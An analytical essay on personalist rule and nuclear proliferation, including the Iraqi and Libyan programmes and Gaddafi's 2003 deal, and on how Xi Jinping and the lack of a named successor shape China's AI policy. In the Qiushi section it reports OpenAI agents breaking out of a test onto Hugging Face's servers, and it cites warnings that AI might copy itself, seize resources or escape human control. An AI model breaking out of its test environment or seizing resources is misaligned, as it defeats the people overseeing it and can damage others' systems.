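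Way and Weeks argue that a finished bomb protects the ruler without relying on generals. It also discourages foreign governments from plotting against the ruler, since they don't want warheads loose in a collapsing state. Way and Weeks also expect personalist rulers to bear the penalties more easily, because they can live off the treasury under sanctions and blame foreign enemies for everyone else's hardship. This last claim is doubtful, because Way and Weeks also cite Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright, who found that sanctions are more likely to destabilise personalist dictators than party or military rulers, perhaps because personalist rulers buy loyalty with income from abroad.

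To test the argument, Way and Weeks recorded whether each country was pursuing nuclear weapons in each year from 1946 to 2009, and dropped a country from the data once it had the weapons. They measured personal rule with their eight-question index up to 1999 and with Wright's data after that. In their 2012 draft, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7 per cent of their years and other regimes in 2.1 per cent, based on programme dates from Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. The gap is narrower with dates from Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, at 5.4 per cent against 2.7 per cent.

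The two lists differ because researchers can reasonably disagree about when nuclear research becomes a weapons programme. Singh and Way distinguish countries that explored nuclear weapons from those that pursued them. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in their *Codebook and Data Notes*, look for a programme to produce weapons, which they treat as a stage before possession.

| Country | Pursuit, according to Singh and Way | Programme, according to Jo and Gartzke |
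|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1982–1995 | 1973–2002 |
| Libya | 1970–2003 | None |
| Egypt | 1965–1974 | None |
| Iran | From 1985 | From 1974 |
| Sweden | None (exploration only) | 1946–1969 |
| Yugoslavia | None (exploration only) | 1953–1963 and 1982–1987 |

Jo and Gartzke leave out Libya and date the start of Iraq's programme to six years before Saddam became president. The disagreement weakens the theory less than one might expect, because personal rule has a larger estimated effect with their dates in the models that adjust for other differences between countries.

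With the full set of controls, a personalist regime's odds of pursuing the bomb in a given year were about five times those of other regimes, based on Singh and Way's dates for weapons programmes, and about six times based on Jo and Gartzke's. When Way and Weeks grouped the remaining autocracies separately, their odds were similar to those of democracies, which would explain why the older studies found so little. Way and Weeks's 2014 article keeps the main conclusion, that personalist regimes are "substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons".

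Counting years of pursuit gives too much weight to long failures, because a country that fails for thirty years counts thirty times. Way and Weeks therefore analysed separately when programmes began, and estimated that personalist regimes started them at about two and a half times the yearly rate of other regimes. Other dates and controls gave figures from 2.4 to 3.2. But only 17 programmes began on one list and 15 on the other. In the basic model with Singh and Way's dates, the standard error implies a 95 per cent range from roughly 0.9 to nearly seven times the rate of other regimes, which includes the possibility of no difference.

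### What to hold constant

The estimated effect of personal rule depends heavily on which differences between countries a researcher adjusts for. Earlier studies usually adjusted for alliances and past conflicts, but Way and Weeks object that personal rule itself affects these. If personalist rulers pick more fights, comparing only countries with similar records of fighting removes part of the effect being studied. Comparing only people in the same occupation would likewise remove part of education's effect on earnings, since education helps determine what job a person gets. Way and Weeks therefore used the number of neighbouring states as their main measure of danger, because a ruler cannot easily change it.

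The number of land neighbours is a crude measure of threat. Brazil has ten, but Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, its navy minister from 1979 to 1984, said that building a bomb there would be "stupid" because the country faced no threats. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) opens with his remark. Both lists of programmes record Brazil as seeking nuclear weapons in exactly those years, so either the minister left something out or the lists are too inclusive.

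Debs and Monteiro offer the main rival explanation, that states seek the bomb because of their strategic position. Their earlier article, *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs 2014), classified possible nuclear states by the threats they faced, their power relative to their enemies and the protection they had from allies. Threats could also help to produce personal rule, because a leader at war can demand powers that colleagues would refuse in peacetime. A dangerous region might therefore explain both the dictatorship and the pursuit of the bomb.

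Way and Weeks partly address the concern that threats explain the link between personal rule and weapons programmes. The estimated effect of personal rule rose when they replaced the count of neighbours with measures of long-running rivalry or involvement in disputes. The effect also remained when they compared each country with itself over time, which controls for fixed features such as geography but not for threats that change.

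Personal rule probably makes a country more likely to start a nuclear programme, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 factors that earlier statistical studies had considered important and found that most did not explain the pattern of proliferation well. Even fewer helped to predict it. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, largely agree, and note that researchers have more explanations than cases. But they add that a weak correlation does not prove a factor has no effect, because the available measures are often poor. Kaplow, in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), finds that the causes of proliferation have changed since 1945. Way and Weeks found no sign that the effect of personal rule had changed over time, but with so few programmes their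 check could easily have missed a change.

### Former rebels

*When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2013) compared the backgrounds of 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000. It found that those who had taken part in a rebellion against the state were 542 per cent more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than comparable leaders who had not.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that people who have fought for power know how easily a government can fall, value independence and distrust foreign protection. These people have also survived great danger, so they may underestimate the cost of a nuclear programme. Fuhrmann and Horowitz define rebels broadly, including Mao, Charles de Gaulle and Park Chung Hee, who took power in South Korea in a coup. Countries that produce rebel leaders may want the bomb for other reasons, so they adjust for civil war, regime type and irregular entry into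 office. The result also holds when they compare leaders of the same country.

Gaddafi came to power in a coup, and in 1959 Saddam joined an attempt to assassinate Iraq's prime minister. Both were therefore former rebels as well as personalist rulers, and the small number of nuclear programmes makes it hard to separate the two influences. *Who Pursues the Bomb* (Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues, 2024) found that leaders who had studied in Western nuclear powers were more likely to seek the bomb, although leaders who had studied in the West in general were less likely to. With so few programmes to study, some of these biographical predictors may be due to chance. If a rebel's distrust of foreign protection does matter, the closest equivalent in AI would be a leader's refusal to depend on another country's chips or models.

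### Why starting is not finishing

In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counts seventeen serious attempts to build the bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he published his count, taking about seventeen years, and Iran's was still unresolved. If the main obstacle were technical, one would expect the later attempts to have been faster and more successful, since the science had become more widely available.

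Hymans explains the slowdown by how governments treat their scientists. In a state with strong professional institutions, politicians who interfere in technical decisions meet resistance, so the experts control their own work. In a neo-patrimonial state, officials expect interference from the "big man" at the top. The more the ruler wants the bomb, the more he meddles, and flatterers push out competent people. Hymans told The Diplomat (2012) that Libya and Iraq were clear examples. He doesn't think money explains the slowdown, because the states that failed were richer on average than those that succeeded. He also doesn't give most of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, because its inspections were so weak before the 1990s that they missed Iraq's large project until after the 1991 Gulf War.

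China seems to be an exception, since it tested a bomb in 1964 under Mao, nine years after starting its programme. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and put expertise ahead of political reliability. Nie finished three years early. Had he finished on time, China would not yet have had a bomb when Mao's Cultural Revolution began in 1966 and sent leading nuclear scientists to work on pig farms. Stalin's physicists also had considerable control over their work, and Hymans says this helps explain how a totalitarian state could build a bomb so quickly.

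The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a different conclusion, using documents and interviews with scientists and former officials in Iraq and Libya. In Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), she writes that neither ruler managed or monitored his programme closely. Saddam and Gaddafi had weakened the state to protect themselves, so they lacked officials who could plan such a project or check its progress.

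#### Iraq, 1981 to 1991

In June 1981 Israel bombed a half-built reactor near Baghdad. Hymans argues that the reactor was not a serious route to a bomb, and that the attack did more to create a weapons programme than to prevent one. Angered by the attack, Iraqi scientists responded eagerly when Saddam ordered them to build a weapon.

Iraq's scientists had to enrich uranium, that is, raise the share of the rare type of uranium atom that can sustain an explosion. According to Braut-Hegghammer, they chose the methods they preferred and kept using them even when the results were poor. The regime alternated between promoting people on merit and through family connections. The programme's leaders concealed major failures and delays from Saddam. He realised he was not getting the full story, but he had nobody who could audit the work. He had forbidden the programme to seek sensitive help abroad,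 but his son-in-law sought it anyway.

In August 1990, Saddam invaded Kuwait while the nuclear programme was at a sensitive stage. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Saddam's main concern was Iraq's economic trouble. The scientists began an emergency effort to make a single bomb within months from a small stock of highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied in the 1970s, but technical problems meant they made almost no progress. When American bombing began in January 1991, the regime ordered its leading nuclear staff to stay inside their facilities as human shields. Post-war inspections ended the programme.

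Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, judges that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans thinks even 1994, the earliest date international inspectors thought possible, is too early, and suspects that Saddam had given up on his scientists before the war. Either way, Saddam had no reliable estimate of when he would have a bomb when he started the war that ended his chance of getting one.

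#### Libya's empty laboratories

Libya's difficulties were more basic. Some staff did not come to work because of the commute, and others had taken second jobs because the pay was so low. Laboratories were empty when the programme was supposed to be expanding. Libya also depended heavily on foreign specialists. During its short border war with Egypt in 1977, the Egyptians on its nuclear staff effectively went on strike for better conditions. They were citizens of the enemy country and hard to replace, so they had some bargaining power even under Gaddafi.

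During the same decade Gaddafi broke up most state institutions in what he called a cultural revolution. Libyan scientists then spent the 1980s trying to make centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, "with zero results", according to Braut-Hegghammer. Saddam's state was easier to use, though he had filled it with competing agencies that blamed one another for failures. Her comparison suggests that a ruler's way of preventing coups matters as much as the extent of his power.

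Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer agree that weak institutions damaged both programmes, but they disagree about whether the rulers interfered too much or supervised too little. Former Iraqi scientists had a reason to stress their independence from a discredited dictator, so their interviews may understate the interference. But they also admitted to hiding failures, which reflects badly on them. Staff absenteeism in Libya is very hard to explain by too much interference. The evidence from Iraq looks more mixed, since Saddam's habit of moving relatives in and out of technical posts was itself a kind of interference. War and foreign pressure also ended some programmes that engineers might have finished.

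Some personalist rulers do finish their weapons programmes, as North Korea's did. An unfinished programme may also be dangerous. *When personalism matters* (2024), published in the journal *Cooperation and Conflict*, finds that among countries that could make the material for a bomb but had not built one, personalist regimes were more likely than others to start international conflicts.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

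The parallels between the bomb and AI are inferences. Both depend on technical specialists. A government can also keep a military AI project secret, and the ruler would then depend on reports from the people running it. A company can train a new model in months, but a country that wants to make its own advanced chips may need a decade or more. Over periods that long, Saddam's and Gaddafi's interest in the bomb rose and fell as wars and unrest at home distracted them.

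Advanced AI is quite different from the bomb because private companies build most of it and sell it to customers, who notice when it fails. A ruler can also compare it with foreign products. Gaddafi's centrifuge laboratory could hardly have gone on failing for a decade if it had needed customers. Firms also have their own reasons to pay engineers properly and make sure they come to work. A ruler who leaves the firms alone can therefore get useful AI with much less supervision than Saddam's scientists needed.

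AI's commercial value should also make regimes differ less in their pursuit of it. Nearly all governments want AI, whether or not anyone can overrule their leader, while most do not want nuclear weapons. Personal rule is therefore likely to have more influence on uses of AI that have no ordinary market, such as weapons that select their own targets. The state is the only customer for these weapons and officials test them in secret, so the manager of a failing project could mislead the ruler much as Iraq's nuclear managers did.

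### Gaddafi's bargain

By the 1990s Libya was under international sanctions, and Gaddafi wanted both nuclear weapons and a return to the world economy. According to Peck, writing for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Libyan officials studied conflicts between nuclear and non-nuclear countries and concluded that the bomb was a passive deterrent that would achieve little. The regime had good reason to reach this conclusion because it could not make centrifuges, and the research may have helped Gaddafi justify giving up the programme, as he already wanted to do.

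Libya approached Britain in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq was beginning, and spent nine months in secret talks with British and American officials. The timing led supporters of the invasion to claim that fear of the same fate had persuaded Gaddafi to give up his weapons programmes. Ray Takeyh, an expert on the region, argued in an analysis for the Center for American Progress that containment, sanctions and diplomacy had persuaded him. In 1999, Libya had already handed over two suspects in the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing, which supports Takeyh's view. The invasion may still have made Gaddafi move faster.

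Threats alone could not have produced a deal. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on the bargaining, argues that an agreement became possible only after Washington stopped trying to remove Gaddafi. Until then, giving up weapons could not make him safe. The chapter describes his son Seif al-Islam as an adviser and the likely heir. Seif held no government post, but he took part in the contacts with Britain. He favoured economic reform and had good reason to prefer inheriting a country that could trade freely. The agreement served his future as well as his father's security, so the prospect of succession probably helped diplomacy in this case. The succession itself remained unsettled, as Gaddafi never formally named Seif his heir and later made another son, Mutassim, national security adviser.

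On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme and long-range missiles. *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) reported that inspectors had since visited ten previously undisclosed nuclear sites and that officials had removed or destroyed the programme's key parts. It presented Libya's disarmament as a model for changing a regime's behaviour without replacing it. A Libyan statement quoted in *Relinquished Nuclear Powers* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2013) predicted that "today the whole world will defend Libya".

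In 2011 Gaddafi sent his forces against an uprising. NATO aircraft attacked them under a United Nations mandate to protect civilians, and in October rebels captured and killed him. Mutassim died the same day, and a militia captured Seif a month later.

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, compared Gaddafi's surrender of his nuclear facilities to a child accepting a chocolate, and told Iranians that their country had increased its nuclear efforts. North Korea's government called the 2003 deal a trick to disarm Libya before invading it. In 2016 its state news agency cited Saddam and Gaddafi as rulers who were destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes, according to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* argues that the two men's deaths may have given other authoritarian leaders a personal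 interest in keeping their nuclear ambitions.

It is hard to know how much any ruler learned from Libya. North Korea had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so Gaddafi's fall gave it a new argument for a decision it had already made. Gaddafi also had no working nuclear weapon to give up. If he had rejected the deal, Libya would most likely still have had no bomb in 2011, and the intervention might have happened anyway. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation drew the opposite lesson from North Korea's, pointing out that Libya's collapse put no nuclear weapons at risk of use or theft. That is a strong argument for everyone except a ruler who expects to be killed in such a collapse.

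George W. Bush and Tony Blair, who made the agreement with Gaddafi, had both left office by 2011. A personalist ruler considering limits on AI would therefore have reason to ask how long a foreign leader's assurances would last. The ruler might accept limits on a technology that does little to keep the regime safe, but would probably demand much more before giving up AI systems used to monitor the army or guard the palace.

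## China: AI policy under Xi Jinping with no named successor

Unlike Saddam and Gaddafi, whose states could not carry out their technical plans, Xi Jinping leads a state with strong ministries and large universities. China's private companies make AI models only some months behind the best American ones. The question is therefore how much of China's AI policy comes from Xi himself and would change under another leader.

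### Who decides

The Communist Party's Politburo, a committee of senior officials, sets the general direction, and its seven-member Standing Committee makes the most important decisions. Xi leads both as general secretary. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan writes that government ministries and agencies write almost all of China's AI regulations. The party bodies above them give political direction and approval but rarely deal with the details. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the two largest AI development plans, in 2017 and 2025. Sheehan warns that the rivalries within this system are very hard for outsiders to follow, and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

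| Body | Who leads it | Role in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo and Standing Committee | Xi Jinping | Approve strategy and settle the largest questions |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Ding Xuexiang | Chooses national research priorities and major projects |
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Cai Qi | Oversees the internet regulator, which registers and tests AI models |
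| National Development and Reform Commission | Zheng Shanjie | Coordinates AI policy across ministries and promotes the use of AI |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Yin Hejun | Funds research and staffs the science commission |

The party created the science commission in 2023 to replace four government groups, the most important of which the premier had chaired. Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, compares the commission with the party body that ran Mao's nuclear and missile programmes from 1962. The new commission has a much larger and more commercial system to manage. It had held three full meetings by early 2024, none of them announced at the time, and most of its membership is still secret. Ding's role as its head did not become public until June 2024.

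Ding worked for about two decades at a materials research institute in Shanghai and later served as Xi's chief of staff. Cheung concludes that Xi keeps the final say, because the commission reports to him directly or through bodies he leads. The commission is much weaker than the one Beria ran for Stalin, though. Stalin's order stopped other agencies from interfering with the bomb project, while Ding's commission has to get ministries with their own budgets and ambitions to agree.

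China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, came late to AI policy. Sheehan reports that the top leadership asked it to coordinate the other ministries after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The leadership never made this role public, and it is unclear how well the coordination works. The agency also leads the "AI+" plan of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy.

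Strategies, major projects and disputes that ministries cannot settle probably reach Xi himself, while the wording of a testing standard probably does not, though this is mostly inference. Xi once chaired the cyberspace commission but has passed it to Cai, his current chief of staff. In *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, Zheng took Ding's appointment as a sign that Xi was delegating more. Neil Thomas, a specialist in Chinese politics at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told Zheng it suggested that Xi felt more secure than in his first two terms.

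Delegating to former and current chiefs of staff saves Xi time without creating independent centres of power. As a result, much of what he hears about AI comes through people who owe their careers to him. They could hide a disappointing domestic chip project or a worrying safety test more easily than the weakness of a model already on sale.

It is hard to say how far China fits the definition of personalist rule. On Way and Weeks's index, Xi would probably score a "yes" on the questions about choosing the Politburo and controlling the security forces, but outsiders can't tell whether the Politburo is a rubber stamp, because it meets in private.

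### What Xi has said about AI

The Politburo holds a study session about every six weeks, usually after a full meeting. An outside expert lectures on one subject, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech. These sessions inform the leaders and show officials throughout the country what Xi cares about.

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. Xi called the technology a strategic means of winning the initiative in global competition and urged scientists to explore its frontiers, according to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025). The second session came on 25 April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the world with a cheap and capable model. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reported that Xi wanted China to master advanced chips and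 basic software, wanted companies to lead innovation, and called the risks of AI "unprecedented". He also asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, two contributors noted that the leadership had not called AI risks "unprecedented" before, though it had been asking for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI since 2018.

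In January 2026 Xi described AI as an "epoch-making" technology. At another Politburo session that month, he raised the danger of losing control of future technologies in general. On 17 July he gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in-person appearance there. He asked how people could get along with thinking machines and stay secure when algorithms take part in decisions (Beijing Review's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026)). He also said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

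In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech was the first time Xi is known to have used "loss of control" about AI in particular. She is not sure he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it, since Chinese officials also use "control" for political control, cybersecurity and independence from foreign suppliers. Xi distinguished risks inherent in AI from those that arise from its use, which may suggest he worries about flaws in the models themselves. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thinks Chinese leaders took safety less seriously when their models lagged and now see it as part of a claim to global leadership.

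In September 2024, China's cyberspace regulator issued a safety framework warning that future AI might copy itself, gather resources and compete with humans for control. A new version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The warning apparently passed from technical officials to the regulator, and reached Xi nearly two years after the first framework. His speeches may often endorse work that ministries have already begun. His endorsement still matters to officials who must decide whether it is safe to spend money or delay a company's product because of a risk that sounds far-fetched.

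### The crackdown on technology firms

The campaign against China's internet companies from 2020 to 2022 shows that the leadership can turn against an industry quickly but repairs the damage slowly. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. His payments and lending company, Ant Group, was days away from raising about $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators stopped the sale on 3 November. The American press reported that Xi had made the decision himself, but Chinese officials have never confirmed this.

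Other agencies soon joined in. The competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, in April 2021. In July the cyberspace regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi, a ride-hailing company that had just listed its shares in New York. The same month the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which wiped out most of the industry. In August it limited children to about three hours of online games a week. Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value.

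The retreat began in March 2022, when the vice-premier Liu He promised more market-friendly policies. In April the Politburo called for ending the campaign and supporting the companies. But the cyberspace regulator fined Didi about 8 billion yuan that July, and Ant received its own large fine in July 2023. By then ChatGPT had appeared, and the gap with the United States alarmed the leadership. Sheehan says this made them reconsider how to balance controlling technology companies with encouraging them.

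The first Chinese rules on chatbots and similar systems are a small example of that change. In April 2023 the regulator published a draft that made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data and their models' output. The final version in July required only effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted research that companies did not offer to the public. The planning agency was its second signatory. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with business leaders in Beijing.

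Personal rule explains only part of this. Ant had been lending on a huge scale with little of its own money at risk, and governments in Europe and the United States were also pursuing large technology companies. A property slump and the cost of Covid-19 lockdowns also helped cause the reversal. But European regulators spent years arguing with companies in court, whereas Chinese companies gave in almost at once, and no parliament or judge slowed the campaign. It is also hard to say how much of the campaign Xi ordered. Some agencies may have been guessing at what he wanted, much as Soviet writers did when they attacked cybernetics.

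If Xi decided after an accident that a company's most advanced model was dangerous, officials could probably stop it within days. That could be very useful in an emergency. Officials would then find it harder to persuade investors and engineers that the rules had settled, and some would move their money or careers abroad.

### General intelligence or wide adoption

Experts disagree about what Xi wants from AI. Johnson, of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, argues that the party has made artificial general intelligence (AGI) a central aim. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The State Council's 2017 plan listed general AI among its research subjects. The city of Beijing founded an AGI institute in 2020 with backing from national ministries, and published measures in 2023 to explore new routes to AGI. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held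 competitions, Shanghai opened a programme in April 2025, and the AI+ plan set targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson thinks advanced research and wide use support each other, because use brings growth and legitimacy and research brings independence from foreign technology.

Several of DigiChina's contributors read the April 2025 session differently. Kristy Loke thinks Beijing believes it can win the competition with Washington by adopting AI more widely, without racing to AGI. She notes that the government had worked on markets, data and access to computing power, and had not put its main resources behind a few chosen AGI companies. Helen Toner points out that the official account did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models, and that the lecturer came from an older branch of the field. Johanna Costigan takes a position in between, expecting officials to accept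 AGI if it is useful to the economy and reasonably safe.

Johnson's case depends partly on translation, because the Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ordinary chatbots. When an industry ministry asks for "general large models", it may want better factory software. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the phrase in 2018. He also cites a speech in which Alibaba's chief executive called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the final goal. The speech is good evidence of Alibaba's ambitions but weak evidence of Xi's. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) also noted Alibaba's ambitions. Toner, on the other side, relies on one short official summary, and officials may leave out an aim that would alarm foreigners.

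The editors' introduction to Di in *China's AI Strategy* describes the leadership as pragmatic about specific uses of AI but attributes to Xi an almost "messianic" faith that AI can solve the country's problems. Both can be true of the same ruler. The same general models serve research and industry, so Beijing has rarely had to choose between them. The choice becomes harder to avoid when advanced chips are scarce and officials must decide whether to give them to one enormous training project or to thousands of companies. If Xi believed that AGI was near and would be decisive, he could order the country to concentrate its resources as Stalin did in 1945, but no such order is public.

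### The warning in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's main journal of theory, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that differ from what people intended and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on such a risk to appear in so authoritative a publication. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of progress.

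The warning is one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan writes much more about fake videos, attacks on water and power systems, poor countries' lack of computing power, and countries that restrict exports in the name of security. The proposed remedies include better tools for detecting risks, clear safety limits, and cooperation that starts with less sensitive subjects such as disease monitoring and disaster relief, but not slowing down.

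The idea was not completely new to the journal's readers either. In July, OpenAI agents that were meant to stay inside a test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, used the incident to argue that more and more people saw loss of control as a real danger. It blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety and insisted that refusing to develop AI was no answer. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, listed six risks from AI, including a threat to China's political system, while Beijing rejected American calls to slow down (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the regulator's latest safety framework also warns that AI may show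 a "self-accelerating trend".

So *Qiushi* probably did not announce a change of policy. The essay appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, and its editors may have wanted foreign governments to notice it. But they also reprinted the passage on their website eleven days later, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which suggests that nobody senior had objected. Someone inside the party might now be able to raise the risk without seeming to copy foreign alarmists. Scientists can even discuss a gentle slowdown. The researcher Zeng Yi told the People's Daily (人民日报, 2026), the party's newspaper, that it would be better to go slightly slower and make superintelligence safe first.

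Qing Yuan could write about human survival at less risk than Malenkov took when he warned about nuclear war in 1954, because Xi had spoken publicly about loss of control over AI in July and had no open rival. That protection might not last if a contest to succeed Xi began.

### Firms, provinces and unfulfilled orders

A history of Chinese AI could also give Xi a minor role, because private companies built the leading models. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou 周, 2026) describes three releases from the summer of 2026, by Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Moonshot's Kimi K3 placed fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking. All three companies published their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and run the models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that no ministry had picked as a national champion.

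Publishing the weights suited the companies, which needed foreign users and could not easily sell expensive subscriptions against American rivals. Xi endorsed the practice in Shanghai after it had succeeded. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, a consultancy, writes in DigiChina that the practice may not last, because training costs are rising and powerful open models are riskier. If companies want to close their models to earn more and Xi wants to keep them open to win influence abroad, the outcome will be good evidence of whether Xi or the companies decide.

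Provinces also have their own plans. Beijing's city government was supporting research on general AI several years before it became prominent in national policy, though with help from two ministries. Cities compete for data centres, start-ups and subsidies, and their officials gain from announcing an AI project whether or not it works. Cheung writes that science had not usually been among the provinces' first priorities. By mid-2024 more than ten had set up science commissions to change that, many led jointly by the provincial party secretary and governor.

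In a speech that *Qiushi* published in October 2026, Xi complained that officials ignored some of his instructions or applied them wrongly, and that some professed loyalty while doing as they pleased. *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (14ymedio, 2026) cites Neil Thomas, Lobsang Tsering and Shengyu Wang of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who warn that Xi is dominant but not omnipotent in a party of about 100 million members. Xi had a reason to exaggerate the disobedience, since the speech appeared during a discipline campaign. Still, a ruler gains little by admitting that people ignore him, so the complaint is probably sincere.

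Foreign pressure explains much of the rest of China's AI policy. American restrictions on chip exports would push any Chinese leader towards self-sufficiency, and Hu Jintao's government adopted a fifteen-year plan for domestic innovation in 2006, before Xi took power. Toner found the 2025 session strikingly consistent with earlier party statements. Xi's own influence is clearest in decisions that require permission, and much weaker over which engineers have good ideas. He can let companies grow or punish them, endorse a safety concern or leave officials to guess his view, and commit China to an agreement.

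### How the succession rules disappeared

After Mao, the party gradually developed habits that limited its leaders. The 1982 constitution limited presidents to two five-year terms. The more powerful post of general secretary had no formal limit, but Hu left it in 2012 after two terms, and by then leaders generally did not start a new term after reaching 68. Successors also had time to prepare. Hu joined the Standing Committee ten years before he took over, and Xi five years before. Before taking over, both also became vice-chairmen of the commission that controls the armed forces.

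Xi dismantled most of the system for leadership succession. No obvious heir joined the Standing Committee at the 2017 party congress, and in March 2018 the legislature removed the limit on presidential terms. In October 2022, at 69, Xi took a third term as general secretary.

The Central Committee, a body of several hundred senior party members, held its fifth full meeting of the current term, on party discipline, from 26 to 29 October 2026. It approved the expulsion of 33 civilian and military officials and promoted Zhang Shengmin, a general prominent in the anti-corruption campaign, to the Politburo. It did not name a successor to Xi. The *South China Morning Post* counted 35 full members of the committee who were under investigation or had lost their seats in the legislature. The next party congress is due in the autumn of 2027, when Xi will be 74.

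Thomas, Tsering and Wang argue that the concentration of power makes it hard for Xi to prepare a successor. He faces the crown prince problem, since naming someone would give power to a subordinate whose decisions he cannot fully predict or control, while delaying keeps his authority intact.

Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias of the Brookings Institution write that Xi has also purged his own allies. They say he can replace the people but not the trust, and they expect him to become more isolated. The analyst Xulio Ríos mentions Ding, 64, as a figure to watch but sees no conclusive sign that Xi has chosen him (14ymedio). The investigation of Chen Jining, announced less than four weeks after the meeting, gave other possible successors a reason to keep quiet.

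### What each outcome would change

A fourth term is by far the most likely outcome, and at first it would change AI policy the least. The AI+ targets for 2030 and the next round of competition over chips would both fall within it. But the term would run until 2032, when Xi will be 79. If AI keeps advancing at its recent speed, the hardest decisions about superintelligence could come in those years, when his circle of trusted advisers may be smaller than it is now. Officials would also pay more attention to who might succeed him. An agency head might delay a costly safety rule or a joint project with another ministry until it was clear which faction would benefit.

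A named heir would help foreign governments more than Chinese engineers. Another country could ask the heir to endorse an agreement on AI, which would make the agreement more likely to last. Inside China, the effect would depend on who the heir was. If Xi chose Ding, companies and provinces would have reason to seek favour with the science commission, and its projects would probably get money and attention faster. But if Xi later turned against him, an investigation could reach the scientists and managers Ding had promoted. If Xi chose someone else, Ding might look like a rival, and the heir might prefer to move important AI work to an agency run by a loyal ally. An heir without Xi's authority would probably also avoid any proposal that looked soft on the United States.

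If Xi died suddenly, the party would have no clear procedure for replacing him. Under its constitution the Central Committee elects a general secretary from the Standing Committee, but nobody succeeds automatically. The vice-president would become president, an office with little power of its own. Work that already has staff and budgets would continue, including the registration and testing of models, the building of data centres and the training of new models by private firms. Decisions that need one person's authority could stall. For example, agencies might disagree about whether to stop a dangerous system, and an informal promise from Xi to a foreign president might no longer hold.

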